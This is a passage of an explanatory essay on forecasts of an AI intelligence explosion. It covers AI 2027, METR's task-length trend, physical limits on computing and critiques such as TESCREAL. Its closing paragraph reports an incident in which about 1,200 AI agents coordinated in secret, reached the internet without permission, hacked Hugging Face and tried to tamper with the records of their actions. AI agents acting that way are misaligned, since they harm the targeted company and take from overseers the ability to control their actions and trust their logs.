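The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the scenario has gained traction among AI researchers. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027, then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent around the end of the year. By November 2025, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat more slowly and gave a date of around 2030. The group moved its estimates earlier again in spring 2026, after progress was faster than it had expected.

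METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. This length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If the faster trend continues, the length will double seven times between September 2026 and the middle of 2028, and AI will then be able to complete projects that take a person several months. At the older pace, seven doublings would take until late 2030.

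These revisions show that evidence can change the forecasts, unlike Teilhard's belief that humanity would reach its goal "infallibly". But forecasters who can always change the date can't easily be proved wrong, so they also need to say in advance what they expect to happen and by when. *AI 2027* did this in unusual detail. A weakness of METR's trend is that it covers mostly computer tasks with clear measures of success. Ord notes that even an infinite score would only mean that AI could do such tasks with perfect reliability, not that it was infinitely intelligent.

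### Ninety-two doublings

Hardware has a ceiling that we can calculate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this unit compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for an H100. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, it will reach the equivalent of about 52 million H100s by the end of 2026, or roughly 10²³ operations per second.

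Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, about 5 × 10²⁷ times what all the world's AI chips can do. Computing capacity would have to double 92 times to reach that limit. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would double every 8.7 months and reach the limit in about 67 years.

The comparison is rough because one 8-bit multiplication consists of several hundred of the elementary steps that Lloyd counts, so the true gap may be eight or nine doublings smaller. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would look like a small piece of the Big Bang, at about a billion degrees, and nobody knows how to build one. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a more realistic computer that stores its information in atomic nuclei. Reaching that limit would take about 56 doublings, or 41 years.

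The present pace is unlikely to last that long. New capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Spending on AI chips and data centres is now close to 1% of world economic output, and the largest buyers have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. If all spending grew that fast, it would equal the world's entire present output in less than nine years. If spending stopped growing and chips only became 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past, 92 doublings would take over 240 years.

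A cosmic endpoint requires far more than a kilogram of matter. The most energy that Krauss and Starkman thought a civilisation could ever collect is equivalent to about 4 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms. Going from one kilogram to that amount would take another 168 doublings, for a total of 260. At the present pace, these doublings would take less than 190 years. But in 190 years light can reach only about 100,000 of the hundreds of billions of stars in our galaxy, and no other large galaxy.

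Exponential growth fails here for the same reason as in Kurzweil's sixth epoch. Even if a civilisation expands at the speed of light, the volume it occupies grows only as the cube of time. That volume can double every 8.7 months for only about the first three years, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away. So a civilisation that already computes as efficiently as physics allows can't sustain anything like today's growth by using the matter of other stars.

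This limit does not affect a forecast about the next ten years. An explosion that made AI research ten times as fast in 17 months would happen in data centres on Earth, long before anyone needed the matter of another star. How far software can improve is much less certain, because nobody has calculated a limit like Lloyd's for it.

### A borrowed story?

Some critics think that forecasts of superintelligence are a religious story in technical language. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a group of related ideologies, which they named TESCREAL after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that they promise a utopia. One link is Julian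 Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society and wrote the introduction to Teilhard's book.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, similarly argued that the technology industry's plans for superintelligence, endless life and space colonisation offer a kind of salvation, in which technology solves every problem and frees people from every limit, including death.

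The history supports much of this charge against the cosmic endpoint. Teilhard was a priest who identified Omega with Christ, and Tipler said that his theory implied God and the resurrection of the dead. The charge fits the intelligence explosion less well. Good's argument includes no final state or salvation, and he ends it by worrying about how to keep the machine under control. But people have often presented the two ideas together, and some of them clearly wanted both to be true.

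An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", and some physicists suspected him of bringing Genesis into cosmology. In the 1960s, astronomers found the background radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind, which was evidence for the idea regardless of who had proposed it or why. Likewise, the value of r doesn't depend on what anyone hopes will happen after death.

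The origins of a belief matter when we rely on people's judgement. If a hundred engineers expect an intelligence explosion because each has studied the evidence separately, their agreement counts for a lot. It counts for much less if they all took the idea from the same novels, or if their companies need investors to believe it. Gebru, Torres and Becker therefore give a good reason to discount confident opinions and ask for measurements that outsiders can repeat. Showing that the forecast is false would take a different kind of argument, and Becker offers some, such as the point that exponential trends end.

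### When the two ideas are confused

Progress in AI does not prove that the universe is headed for a cosmic endpoint, though people who confuse the two ideas may think it does. If there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds a superhuman AI, and a one in a thousand chance that such an AI would then survive, spread and devote all the matter it could reach to computing, the chance of reaching a cosmic endpoint in this way is one in 2,000. If new results made superhuman AI certain, that chance would rise only to one in a thousand. AI research could raise it further only by also providing evidence about such an AI's goals and whether it would last.

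The reverse mistake is to treat evidence against a cosmic endpoint as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The accelerating expansion of the universe is strong evidence against Tipler's Omega Point, but it doesn't affect how quickly AI can improve in the 2020s. Nothing grows forever, but this matters to the forecast only if the limit is close enough to stop the first few doublings.

If the universe were bound to produce an intelligence explosion, there would be little point in trying to prevent or slow one. Chan and colleagues, however, assume that the outcome depends on what people choose. Their proposals rely on this assumption, including one that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.

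Someone who rightly rejects the cosmic story may also dismiss dangers unrelated to it. In an incident OpenAI reported in July 2026, for example, about 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.
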